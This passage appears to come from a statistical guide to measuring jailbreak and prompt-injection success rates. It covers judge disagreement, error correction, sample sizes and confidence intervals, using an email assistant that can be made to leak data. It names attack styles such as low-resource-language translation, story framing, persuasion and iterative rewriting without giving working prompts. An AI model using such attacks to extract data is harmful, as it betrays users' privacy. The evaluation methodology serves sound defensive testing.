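*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a security scanner's results depend on its judge. The study used Garak, an open-source scanner that sends prepared attacks to a model and scores the responses, mostly with fixed rules. The researchers ran 25 of Garak's attack categories three times on each of three models (Mistral-Small, CommandA and GPT-5-mini) at temperature 0. They then scored the roughly 23,000 responses twice, once with Garak's own judges and once with a Grok 4.1 model that followed a general scoring guide.

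In 22 of the 25 categories, the two disagreed on more than 5% of the responses, the study's limit for calling a category reliable. In six categories, they disagreed on more than half. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97%.

Two judges can disagree on individual responses and still report the same success rate, for example if they disagree on 10% of responses, half in each direction. Disagreement also doesn't show which judge is wrong, so Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, independently judge the responses in the 22 unreliable categories. Garak's judges agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72% of these responses, and Grok agreed with it on 89%.

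The average combines categories with very different levels of agreement. For requests to generate malware, Garak's judge matched GPT-5.2 only 21% of the time, against 95% for Grok. In the category with the highest disagreement, Garak's judge matched on 2% of responses. Reversing its verdicts would have raised agreement to 98%, so it was probably checking for something different rather than making random mistakes. Garak's rules matched GPT-5.2 more often than Grok did in four categories, including one that tests whether a model reproduces known text (88% against 79%). Replacing every rule with a language model would therefore have made some results worse. A majority vote of three model judges matched GPT-5.2 slightly less often than Grok alone.

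These accuracy figures measure agreement with GPT-5.2, another language model, which may share some of Grok's biases. In the only human check, one of the researchers labelled 200 responses. GPT-5.2 agreed with 93% of those labels, with ten false positives and four false negatives. The study gives stronger evidence for the claim that Garak's success rates depend on the judge than for the claim that Grok's verdicts are 89% correct.

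### One attack, measured at 96.0% and 2.7%

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reported an even larger effect in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They ran eight attack methods on three small open-weight models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using the same 50 harmful requests each time. The judges were a keyword rule that looks for refusals, a trained classifier, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was.

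One attack translated each request into languages for which models have little training data and translated the answers back into English. The keyword rule counted 144 of 150 request-model pairs as successes (96.0%), the classifier counted 94 (62.7%), and the Qwen3 judge counted 4 (2.7%). The attack ranked first of the eight under the keyword rule and last under Qwen3. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 translated the request back instead of answering it.

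The Qwen3 judge was sometimes more lenient than the others. For an attack that wraps the request in a fictional story, it counted 56 successes where the classifier counted none. For an attack based on persuasion, it gave all 50 of Vicuna's responses the maximum score, while the keyword rule counted 46 successes. That perfect score is suspect because the same Qwen3 model had written the persuasive texts and the researchers hadn't checked its verdicts against human labels. The 2.7% is more believable than the 96.0% because the manual reading supports it, but neither is a validated success rate.

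A follow-up kept the Qwen3 judge but changed how many responses each attack could use on Vicuna. At first, the story attack got one response per request and succeeded on 32% of requests. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request got five searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. When the story attack got five responses and the rewriting attack got one search of up to five rounds, the rates were 66% and 16%, respectively. The ranking reversed, but the change affected both the number of responses and the number of starting points for the search, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. The researchers ran each version once on 50 requests and don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

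### Judge temperature and repeated verdicts

A language model acting as a judge can give different verdicts on the same text, as Larsen's data showed. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), at Qualcomm, studied how this affects success rates. They combined four attack methods, five open-weight target models and two sizes of the Llama Guard classifier. They varied the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 and collected up to ten verdicts on each result, counting an attempt as successful only if every verdict was "harmful".

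At judge temperature 0, asking the judge ten times gave the same success rate as asking once. At higher temperatures, the rate fell as more verdicts were required. The largest effect was on a multi-turn attack, whose success rate under the ten-verdict rule fell from 86% at judge temperature 0 to 32% at temperature 1.

The paper's introduction and results section are inconsistent about the direction of this effect. The introduction states that a higher judge temperature inflates the single-verdict success rate by up to 54 percentage points, but the results section describes the 54 points as a fall from 86% to 32% under the ten-verdict rule. The fall makes mathematical sense, because if a judge labels a borderline response harmful 90% of the time at temperature 1, the chance of ten "harmful" verdicts in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%. At temperature 0, the same response would probably get the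 same verdict all ten times. With a single verdict, a higher temperature could raise or lower the rate, depending on whether more responses lie just above or just below the borderline.

The paper also reports two sizes for its test set. The results section gives ten prompts, so one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 points, while an appendix bases its confidence intervals on 1,000 prompts with five seeds each. Reported rates such as 86%, 32%, 96% and 80% are all multiples of 2%, which fits ten prompts with five seeds each, or 50 results. If that is right, the fall from 86% to 32% is a change from 43 successes to 16 on only ten different prompts. The direction of the change is credible, but its size could be very different on another set of prompts.

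Monteuuis and colleagues recommend requiring more than five harmful verdicts to remove what they consider inflation. This rule removes false positives but also real successes. A judge that recognises a real success 90% of the time on each independent verdict would usually fail to confirm it ten times in a row. Ten verdicts on one response also measure the judge's consistency, whereas measuring the attack's consistency would take ten attempts.

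An assessor who uses a model as a judge should normally set its temperature to 0 and record the setting. Hosted models can still vary. In a side experiment at temperature 0, Monteuuis and colleagues found that repeated answers to harmless prompts matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Short verdicts should vary less than long answers, but the assessor can easily check by judging a sample of responses twice and counting the verdicts that change. This check doesn't replace a comparison with human labels, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

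### Correcting the observed rate

If the judge's two error rates are known, the assessor can correct the success rate for them. The judge reports some of the real successes and adds some of the failures:

observed rate = (true rate × true-positive rate) + ((1 - true rate) × false-positive rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate - false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate - false-positive rate)

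*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on the accuracy of screening tests. Suppose a judge reports success in 20% of attempts, recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly reports 10% of failures as successes. The corrected rate is (0.20 - 0.10) / (0.90 - 0.10), or 12.5%. In a test of 400 attempts, there would be 50 real successes and 350 failures. The judge would report 45 of the real successes and 35 of the failures as successes, for a total of 80, or 20% of attempts.

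A judge that labels 10% of failed attempts as successes and 10% of successful attempts as failures overstates any true success rate below 50% and understates any rate above it. For other error rates, the false positives and false negatives cancel when the true rate equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. Attacks on well-defended systems usually fail, so overstatement is the more common problem. If the true rate were 1%, the rate measured with the 10% judge would be 10.8%.

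The formula can give a negative answer. If the observed rate for this judge had been 8% instead of 20%, the corrected rate would be -2.5%, which means the data are compatible with no successes. The correction also becomes unstable when the two rates in the denominator are close together. For OpenAI Moderation in the table above, these rates are 27% and 4.5%, so the formula multiplies any error in the observed rate by more than four.

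Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, multiplying the observed success rate by the judge's precision, the share of reported successes that are real. This correction ignores successes the judge missed, and precision depends on the true success rate as well as on the judge. In the example, 45 of 80 reported successes are real, a precision of 56%. If half of all attempts succeeded, the same judge's precision would be 90%. Precision measured on one attack therefore can't correct the results of an attack with a different success rate.

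### How false successes accumulate

Even a low false-positive rate can greatly inflate an any-of-k success rate. Suppose an attack never works and the judge wrongly marks 2% of failed responses as successes. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 responses is 1 - 0.98^100, or about 87%. A test with 100 responses per goal would therefore show the attack achieving about 87% of its goals. In practice, a judge's mistakes tend to concentrate on certain kinds of response, so fewer goals would be affected, but those goals would be wrongly counted as achieved almost every time.

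This probably happened in data from Nguyen and colleagues. They sent 50 requests to Llama 2, each 100 times, with no attack. With one response per request, the success rate was 0% under every judge. With 100 responses, it was 100% under the keyword rule, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the Qwen3 judge. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the rate at about 42%. Some responses were incoherent text that contained words from the request. The same problem may explain part of the 83% success rate that Chouldechova and colleagues obtained by repeating plain requests 50 times at a high temperature.

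When successes are rare, it takes little work for a person to read every response that the judge marks as a success, which in the example above would be about two in every 100 attempts. If an automated search stops at the first reported success and that report is false, the goal remains untested, and the search has to resume from where it stopped. A search that uses the judge's score as feedback may also start producing text that the judge wrongly marks as a success. A different judge, or preferably a state check, should then decide the final result.

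### Why each target needs its own error rates

Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can make two equally vulnerable targets look different. In their example, attacks on both targets succeed half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of the responses from each correctly. On the first target, the judge detects 76% of successes and mislabels 16% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it detects 90% of successes and mislabels 30% of failures, so the measured rate is 60%. They also cite a real case in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe behaviour as harmful, but rarely made such mistakes on other models.

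Wan and colleagues' counts show the effect of ignoring such differences. The HarmBench classifier recognised 17 of 22 real successes on Llama 2 but only 10 of 26 on Llama 3. Most of the successes it missed on Llama 3 were answers to misinformation requests.

| Success rate | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier, uncorrected | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| Corrected with error rates pooled over both models | 6.9% | 2.4% |

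The pooled correction makes the false difference between the models larger. Correcting each model with its own error rates recovers the human figures exactly, which always happens when the labels cover the whole test. Attack methods also need separate error rates, because a method that provokes incoherent text will cause more false positives than one that provokes clear answers. So do the versions of the email assistant before and after a model update, because the new model may refuse in a style that the judge scores differently.

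### Estimating the error rates by hand

To estimate the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates for one target, the assessor needs a sample of the target's responses that a person has labelled against the written criterion without seeing the judge's verdicts. The true-positive rate is the share of hand-labelled successes that the judge reported as successes, and the false-positive rate is the share of hand-labelled failures that it reported as successes. The sample must include responses that the judge rejected, or it won't show the successes the judge missed. It should also cover all the wordings in the test. If a second person labels part of the sample independently, the assessor can see how far the labels are open to dispute.

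These error rates are estimates too. Llama Guard 3's true-positive rate of 94% in the table above rests on 48 successes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 98%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues carry this uncertainty into the corrected success rate. Write p for the observed rate in n attempts, r for the corrected rate, f for the false-positive rate measured on m0 labelled failures, and t for the true-positive rate measured on m1 labelled successes. The standard error, which measures how far the corrected rate typically lies from the truth, is approximately:

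√( p(1-p)/n + (1-r)² × f(1-f)/m0 + r² × t(1-t)/m1 ) / (t - f)

Suppose the 20% comes from 400 attempts and the error rates come from a separate sample of 100 failures and 100 successes. The three terms under the root are 0.00040, 0.00069 and 0.00001, and the standard error is 4.2 percentage points. The corrected rate of 12.5% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 21%. A small-sample adjustment that Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend changes the interval to 3% to 20%. An assessor who assumed the judge made no errors would have reported 20% with an interval of about 16% to 24%, which doesn't contain the corrected rate.

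Uncertainty about the false-positive rate is the largest contributor to the margin of error, so labelling more failures would help most. Running more attempts would help less, because even an unlimited number would leave a margin of 6.5 points either side. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a rule for dividing the labels between failures and successes, which in this example means labelling four failures for every success. Labelling 160 failures and 40 successes reduces the margin from 8.1 points to 7.2.

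It may be better for the assessor to ignore the judge and use only hand labels. If a person labelled 200 randomly chosen attempts from the test, the margin would be about 4.6 points. For a judge that is right 90% of the time on both successes and failures, the formulas of Lee, Zeng and colleagues imply that hand labels alone give the more precise estimate when the true success rate is below 17% or above 83%. For a judge that is right 95% of the time, the limits are 6% and 94%. They tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to beat hand labels, though one judge was accurate enough on an easier task.

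The same 200 labels give the most precise estimate when the judge's verdicts are used to choose which attempts a person reads. In the example, the assessor would check all 80 reported successes and a random 120 of the 320 reported failures. If 45 of the 80 are real and 2 of the 120 are missed successes, the estimate is 45 plus 320 × 2/120, or about 50 successes in 400 attempts. The margin is then about 3.5 points. This works because, when successes are rare, nearly all the uncertainty is about the attempts the judge flagged, and a person has read all of those.

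The correction formula is still useful when the labels come from an earlier test, or when a reader knows the judge's error rates and wants to adjust a published success rate. Unlike methods that reuse the judge's precision from the labelled sample, it works even if attacks succeeded more often in that sample than in the new test. But it requires the judge to have the same error rates in both, which is doubtful if the target, the attack method, or the judge's model or instructions have changed.

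## Deciding how many attempts to run

Forty attempts are enough to show that the email assistant can leak data, but too few to measure the leak rate precisely or to tell whether a new filter has halved it. An assessor therefore has to decide what the test is for before choosing the number of attempts. The formulas below assume independent attempts, a constant success probability p and a judge that makes no errors.

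### Seeing a failure at least once

The chance that n attempts produce no success is (1 - p)^n. An assessor who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one success sets this equal to 5% and solves for n, rounding up:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 - p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 99% chance, 0.01 replaces 0.05.

| Success probability of one attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success | For a 99% chance |
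|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 15% | 19 | 29 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The p in this formula is the lowest rate the company would want to know about, not the rate the assessor expects. If the company receives 1,000 malicious emails a year, a 1% rate means about ten leaks, and the assessor should plan for 299 attempts. Stopping much earlier risks missing an attack that works. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% success probability has only about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

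An assessor needs more attempts when the judge misses some successes. If the judge recognises only 80% of them, an attack that works 15% of the time appears to work 12% of the time, and the assessor needs 24 attempts instead of 19.

Published tests often use far fewer attempts. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that reach an agent through poisoned tools, runs each test case five times and averages the results. Five runs can be enough to estimate an average over many cases, but an attack that works one time in ten has a 59% chance of failing in all five.

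### Estimating the rate to a chosen precision

To estimate p within a margin of e on either side, with 95% confidence, the usual approximation is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 - p) / e²

The 1.96 comes from the normal curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. The formula requires a guess at p, which can come from a pilot or be set to 50%, the value that gives the largest n.

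| Margin of error | Attempts if p is about 15% | Attempts if p is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 49 | 96 |
| ±5 points | 196 | 384 |
| ±3 points | 544 | 1,067 |
| ±1 point | 4,898 | 9,604 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many attempts. The 40 attempts against the email assistant give a margin of about 11 percentage points, so with a measured success rate of 15%, the true rate could easily be 5% or 25%.

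Freenor and colleagues used this formula to choose their number of attacks, 384, but they repeated each attack 50 times, which leaves a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points on any single attack's success rate. A design can therefore estimate the average success rate across attacks well but the rates of individual attacks poorly.

The approximation fails when the true rate is near 0 or 1. Suppose the true rate is 1% and the assessor wants a margin of 5 points. The formula gives a sample size of only 16 attempts, and 85% of such tests will produce no successes. Putting the observed 0% back into the formula then gives a margin of zero, as if the assessor had proved that the attack never works. A common rule of thumb is to use the formula only if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least ten.

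A fixed margin in percentage points is also of little use for a rare event, because an estimate of 1%, give or take 5 points, is too imprecise. A margin relative to the rate is more useful. Estimating a rate to within half its own value takes about 88 attempts at 15% and about 1,520 at 1%. Both tests should produce around 13 to 15 successes, so for rare events the expected number of successes is a better guide to precision than the number of attempts.

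If the rate is meant to cover a family of wordings, the assessor multiplies n by the design effect described earlier. With four attempts per wording and a correlation of 0.3, the required number of attempts rises from 196 to about 372.

### Detecting a change

Suppose an attack succeeds 20% of the time and the company hopes that a new filter has cut this to 10%. The power of a test is the chance that it detects such a fall if the fall is real. For 80% power, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference between two identical versions, the approximate number of attempts on each version is:

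n = 7.85 × (p1(1 - p1) + p2(1 - p2)) / (p1 - p2)²

Here p1 and p2 are the old and new rates, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 0.84 is the normal-curve value for 80% power. For a fall from 20% to 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 attempts per version and 400 in total.

| Old rate | New rate | Attempts on each version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | about 55 |
| 15% | 5% | about 140 |
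| 20% | 10% | about 200 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 20% | 15% | about 900 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,670 |

With 40 attempts on each version, the chance of detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 20% to 10% is only about 24%. The measured difference would have to be at least 16 points to be statistically significant, so any test that detected the fall would overestimate its size.

If the assessor reuses the original 40 attempts and runs more only on the new version, the uncertainty in the old rate remains, and even an unlimited number of new attempts would raise the power to only about 35%. The assessor therefore has to test the old version again, so the company should keep a copy of it.

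The case in the last row of the table is common with well-defended models. Kaur calculated the power of eight public test suites to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, assuming one attempt per prompt and a test that looks only for a fall. Power ranged from 14.9% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59.3% for one of 2,100. It was 22.6% for AdvBench and 18.7% for HarmBench, two widely cited sets of harmful requests. The 1% and 0.5% rates are assumed, not measured on particular models, and one of the eight suites measures unnecessary refusals, so the figures show the power of a given sample size and don't rank the suites. If two models with rates of about 1% get similar scores on a few hundred prompts, one could easily be twice as vulnerable as the other.

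### What zero successes can show

An assessor who sees no success in n attempts still has to state how high the rate could be. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a run of n failures would have just a 5% chance:

(1 - p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 - p) = -3.00. For small p, ln(1 - p) is almost exactly -p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

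| Result | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 0 of 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 0 of 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 0 of 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 0 of 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

A result of 0 in 50 is still consistent with a true success rate of nearly 6%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 50 emails would have a 95% chance of at least one leak. The approximation behind this figure is poor below about 20 attempts, but it errs on the cautious side.

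This limit is one-sided, since a rate can't fall below zero. Some publications instead report the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which is about 7.1% for 0 successes in 50 attempts.

Illendula and colleagues report several results of this kind. One style of attack text failed in all 50 runs in each of eight conditions, and they write that it never succeeds. The true success rate in each condition could still be as high as 5.8%. Pooling all 400 failures lowers the upper limit to 0.75%, but only for the average over the eight conditions. One condition could have a rate of almost 6% if the other seven were at zero. The study also shows that a clean result for one text implies little about others, because attacks with the same goals in a different style succeeded in up to 50% of runs.

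If the judge recognises only 80% of successes, the upper limit on the success rate must be divided by 0.8, so the limit for 0 reported successes in 50 attempts is 7.3%.

### Kaur's limits on clean results

An upper limit shows which success rates a clean result hasn't ruled out. Kaur instead asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Kaur works for APIsec Research Labs, part of a security-testing company with a commercial interest in how much testing its customers think they need. However, readers can check the calculations themselves, and Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary.

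The calculation compares two possible failure rates for the target, p and half of p. A clean result is only slightly more likely under the lower rate. If p is 1%, the probability that an attempt is clean is 0.99 under the higher rate and 0.995 under the lower one. Each clean attempt therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the higher rate by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. It takes 138 clean attempts to halve the odds, 458 to cut them to a tenth and 915 to cut them to a hundredth.

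| What n clean attempts achieve | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of p against p/2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A target with rate p has at most a 5% chance of this result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The second row applies the formula for seeing at least one failure to a test with none. A clean result is much better at ruling out a high rate than at showing that a rate has halved. After 299 clean attempts, the odds of a 1% rate against a rate of zero fall by a factor of 20, but its odds against a rate of 0.5% fall by a factor of only about 4.5.

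An assessor should choose a row based on how harmful a wrong decision would be. Under Kaur's rule, if approving an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the system seemed equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, the test has to cut the odds that it is unsafe to a hundredth. That takes 915 attempts without a successful attack for a 1% success rate, which is feasible for most companies, and over 92,000 for a 0.01% rate, which usually isn't.

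For very rare harms, no realistic test is large enough. Kaur assumes that no one could run more than 100,000 prompts and finds that, for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result wouldn't halve the odds. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is this rare, but if one is, the case for safety needs evidence other than larger benchmarks. For the email assistant, this could be a technical control that blocks mail to unapproved addresses.

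Under this approach, a single success can be evidence for the lower of two attack success rates. At a rate of 1%, a test of 520 prompts would produce about five successes on average, so seeing only one raises the odds of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate about sevenfold. If the rates being compared were 0.1% and 0.05%, one success would favour the higher one.

### Testing the assumption of independence

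All these numbers depend on attempts being independent, and Kaur acknowledges that prompts written from shared templates weaken this assumption. Suppose that one wording in 50 leaks data half the time and the other 49 never do, so the average rate is 1%. An assessor who tries 300 randomly chosen wordings once each has about a 5% chance of seeing no leak, as the formula predicts. That chance is higher if the assessor makes the same 300 attempts by repeating a smaller number of wordings.

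| Design with 300 attempts | Chance of seeing no leak |
|---|---|
| 300 wordings, 1 attempt each | 5% |
| 60 wordings, 5 attempts each | 31% |
| 15 wordings, 20 attempts each | 74% |

With 15 wordings, the assessor should expect a clean result, so it is almost no evidence that the average rate is below 1%. Kaur advises against correcting for this by putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, which is only defined for a whole number of independent attempts. One cautious alternative is to treat each wording as a single trial. None of the 15 wordings produced a leak in 20 attempts, which supports the weak claim that the upper limit on the share of wordings that would do so is 18%.

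Adaptive searches violate the assumption more severely, so both Kaur and *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on the control of coding agents, count a whole search as one trial, as recommended earlier.

One such trial can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a search that would break 90% of unsafe targets and only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails once, the odds that the target is unsafe fall to a ninth of their previous value. With fixed prompts, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean attempts at a harm rate of 0.1%. But a search with a high attack success rate can be poor at telling unsafe targets from acceptable ones. If it would break 90% of unsafe targets and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed searches would cut the odds by a factor of only 7.6.

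Assessors rarely know these percentages. Kaur recommends measuring the first on a positive control, a reference system known to have the weakness. For the email assistant, the assessor could make a copy, switch off its filter and protective instructions, and check how often the search breaks it. If the search usually fails against the copy too, its failure against the real assistant is very little evidence that the assistant lacks the weakness.

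### Why three samples per prompt is the answer to another question

Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt for "95% reliability", meaning agreement with the majority verdict from all the runs of a prompt. As explained earlier, this is the wrong target for an attack that usually fails. When Larsen drew three runs of Llama 3.1 8B from all four temperatures, they agreed with that verdict for 95.1% of requests. The October 2026 version adjusts the advice to the temperature, recommending one run for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when the runs mix several temperatures.

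Most of that agreement comes from easy cases. In this part of the study, 68% of requests got the same verdict in all 20 runs, so even a single run was certain to match. For the remaining 32%, a single run differed from the 20-run majority verdict about 23% of the time, and the majority of three runs differed about 15% of the time.

Three attempts are too few to find an intermittent failure reliably or to estimate its rate. If an attack works 15% of the time, there is a 61% chance that none of the three will succeed. Three attempts can also only produce measured rates of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

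### What the attempts cost

Larger tests are cheap for a chatbot but can be expensive for an agent that takes many steps. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, tested attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, with up to 50 steps per attempt. One round of 50 cases cost about $150 with Claude Opus 4.6 ($3 per attempt), $250 with Claude Opus 4.8 ($5) and $25 with Gemini 3.5 Flash ($0.50). Writing the attacks with another model added about $1 per round and analysing the failures added at most $10, so running the target accounted for nearly all the cost with the two Claude models.

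At these prices, the sample sizes calculated above would cost roughly the following:

| Purpose | Attempts | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See a 10% failure at least once | 29 | $87 | $145 | $15 |
| Estimate a 15% rate to within 5 points | 196 | $590 | $980 | $98 |
| See a 1% failure at least once | 299 | $900 | $1,500 | $150 |
| Detect a fall from 20% to 10% | 400 | $1,200 | $2,000 | $200 |
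| Detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% | 9,340 | $28,000 | $46,700 | $4,670 |

These figures leave out staff time, which can easily cost more than the model if a person reviews every attempt. Even so, a company about to give an agent access to its email could afford most of the tests in the table, and only the last row would strain a typical budget. If the assessor can't afford the planned number of attempts, it is better to calculate what a smaller test could detect, and decide whether that is worth knowing, before running it.

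### Screening first, then confirming

A two-stage plan saves money when only a few of many wordings are likely to work. The assessor first tries every wording a few times, then runs a larger test on those that succeeded at least once.

Suppose an assessor has 50 attack wordings to test against the email assistant. Five of them work 30% of the time and the other 45 work 1% of the time, but the assessor doesn't know which are which. Screening each wording with five attempts takes 250 attempts. A strong wording has an 83% chance of at least one success and a weak one has a 5% chance, so on average about four strong wordings and two weak ones pass the screen. Testing each of these with 40 fresh attempts takes about 255 more. The two stages take around 505 attempts in total, compared with 2,000 for testing all 50 wordings 40 times each. At $5 per attempt, this saves about $7,500.

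The screening misses about one of the five strong wordings. Running ten attempts per wording instead of five would find 97% of them but double the number of attempts in the first stage. The assessor shouldn't describe the wordings that failed the screening as safe, since 0 successes in 5 attempts is consistent with a success rate of up to 45%.

The assessor also has to keep the results of the two stages separate because they estimate different rates. The first stage gave every wording the same number of attempts, so it estimates the family's average rate, which is 3.9% in this example. The second stage estimates the rates of the selected wordings. Pooling all 505 attempts would give a rate of about 12%, three times the average, because the strong wordings received most of the extra attempts. Before the test starts, the assessor should write down the number of attempts in each stage and the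 rule for deciding which wordings advance.

### When to stop

Many assessors stop as soon as an attack works. This is sensible if the purpose is to show that the failure exists, but dividing one success by the number of attempts then gives a rate that is too high on average. An attack with a 15% success probability has a 15% chance of working on the first attempt, and the assessor would then report 100%. Success on the second attempt gives 50%, and on the third, 33%. The average over all possible results is:

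p × ln(1/p) / (1 - p)

For p = 15% this is 33%, more than twice the true rate. For p = 1% it is 4.7%.

Leaving out the cases in which the attack never succeeded makes the error worse. Xiong and colleagues stopped each case at its first success, with a limit of ten attempts. The attack on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 12 of 50 cases, and in those 12 the first success took 3.2 attempts on average. The success rate per attempt is about one in three if calculated from those 12 cases alone, but about 3% if the other 38, which used all ten attempts, are included. The paper itself reports the share of cases broken within ten attempts, which stopping early doesn't affect.

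The simplest valid rule is to fix the number of attempts in advance and run all of them, whatever happens. If the rate is hard to guess, the assessor can fix the number of successes instead. The test continues until the r-th success, where r is at least 2, and if that takes N attempts, the estimate is:

(r - 1) / (N - 1)

The formula leaves out the last attempt because the rule guarantees that it is a success. If the assessor stops at the fifth leak, on attempt 33, the estimate is 4/32, or 12.5%. A limit on the number of attempts controls the cost. If the limit is 100 and only three leaks have occurred by then, the estimate is the ordinary proportion, 3%. With these two formulas, the average estimate over many tests equals the true rate exactly.

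Stopping at the first success is also valid for a pass-or-fail test. The company might decide that the assistant passes only if 50 attempts produce no leak, in which case attempts after the first leak can't change the result. An assistant with a leak rate of 6% or more has less than a 5% chance of passing. The rule is strict, because an assistant with a 1% leak rate will fail about 40% of such tests. But repeating a failed test without changing anything makes passing easier. An assistant with a 3% leak rate has a 22% chance of passing a single test and a 52% chance of passing at least one of three.

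If an automated judge decides when to stop, it also determines which responses a second judge can assess later, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. If the first judge wrongly reports a leak on attempt 12, the second can only record twelve failures, even if attempt 30 would have been a real success. An assessor who wants to compare judges should therefore collect the full number of responses from every attack before scoring any of them.

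Checking the results repeatedly during a comparison causes a similar problem. Suppose the assessor compares two identical versions of the assistant after every 40 attempts on each and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. With five checks, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. An assessor who wants to be able to stop early can plan the five checks in advance and require significance at the 1% level at each, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm at or below 5%.

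## Calculating confidence intervals and comparing two rates

The email assistant leaked data in 6 of its 40 planned attempts, a one-attempt rate of 15%. A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty in that rate. If many assessors ran the same test and each calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. With some common methods, the share is well below 95%, especially when attacks rarely succeed.

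### The normal interval and the Wilson interval

The textbook method assumes that the results of repeated tests scatter around the true rate in the shape of a normal curve:

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 - rate) / n)

For 6 leaks in 40 attempts, the leak rate is 15% and the standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 40), or 0.0565. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 11.1 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of 3.9% to 26.1%.

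The method is unreliable at low rates because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate, as if it were the true rate. If the assistant had leaked in none of the 40 attempts, the standard error would be zero and the interval would run from 0% to 0%, although the rule of three gives an upper limit of 7.5%. With one leak, the interval would run from -2.3% to 7.3%, which includes impossible negative rates.

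The Wilson interval, published in 1927, instead gives each possible true rate its own standard error. It contains every rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed 15%. With 40 attempts, a true rate of 7.06% has a standard error of 4.05 points, and 7.06 + 1.96 × 4.05 = 15.0, so 7.06% is the lower limit. Solving for both limits gives a formula with a centre and a margin, where z is 1.96:

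centre = (rate + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

margin = z × √(rate × (1 - rate)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 6 in 40, z² is 3.84 and z²/n is 0.096. The centre is (0.15 + 0.048) / 1.096, or 18.1%. The square root is √(0.00319 + 0.00060), or 0.0615, so the margin is 1.96 × 0.0615 / 1.096, or 11.0 points. The interval is 7.1% to 29.1%. Its centre is above 15% because the formula in effect adds about two successes and two failures to the data. For 0 in 40, the formula gives an interval of 0% to 8.8%.

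### Exact and Bayesian intervals

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal curve. For 6 successes in 40 attempts, the upper limit of the 95% interval is the true rate at which 6 or fewer successes would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit is the rate at which 6 or more would. Its coverage, the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true rate, is never below 95%, but the interval is usually wider than necessary.

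A Bayesian interval starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which true rates seemed plausible before the test. A common prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 6 successes and 34 failures, this uniform prior becomes a beta distribution with parameters 1 + 6 and 1 + 34, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

| Method | 6 leaks in 40 | 0 leaks in 40 | Coverage with 40 attempts if the true rate is 5% |
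|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.9% to 26.1% | 0% to 0% | 87% |
| Wilson | 7.1% to 29.1% | 0% to 8.8% | 95% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 5.7% to 29.8% | 0% to 8.8% | 99% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 7.2% to 29.2% | 0.1% to 8.6% | 95% |

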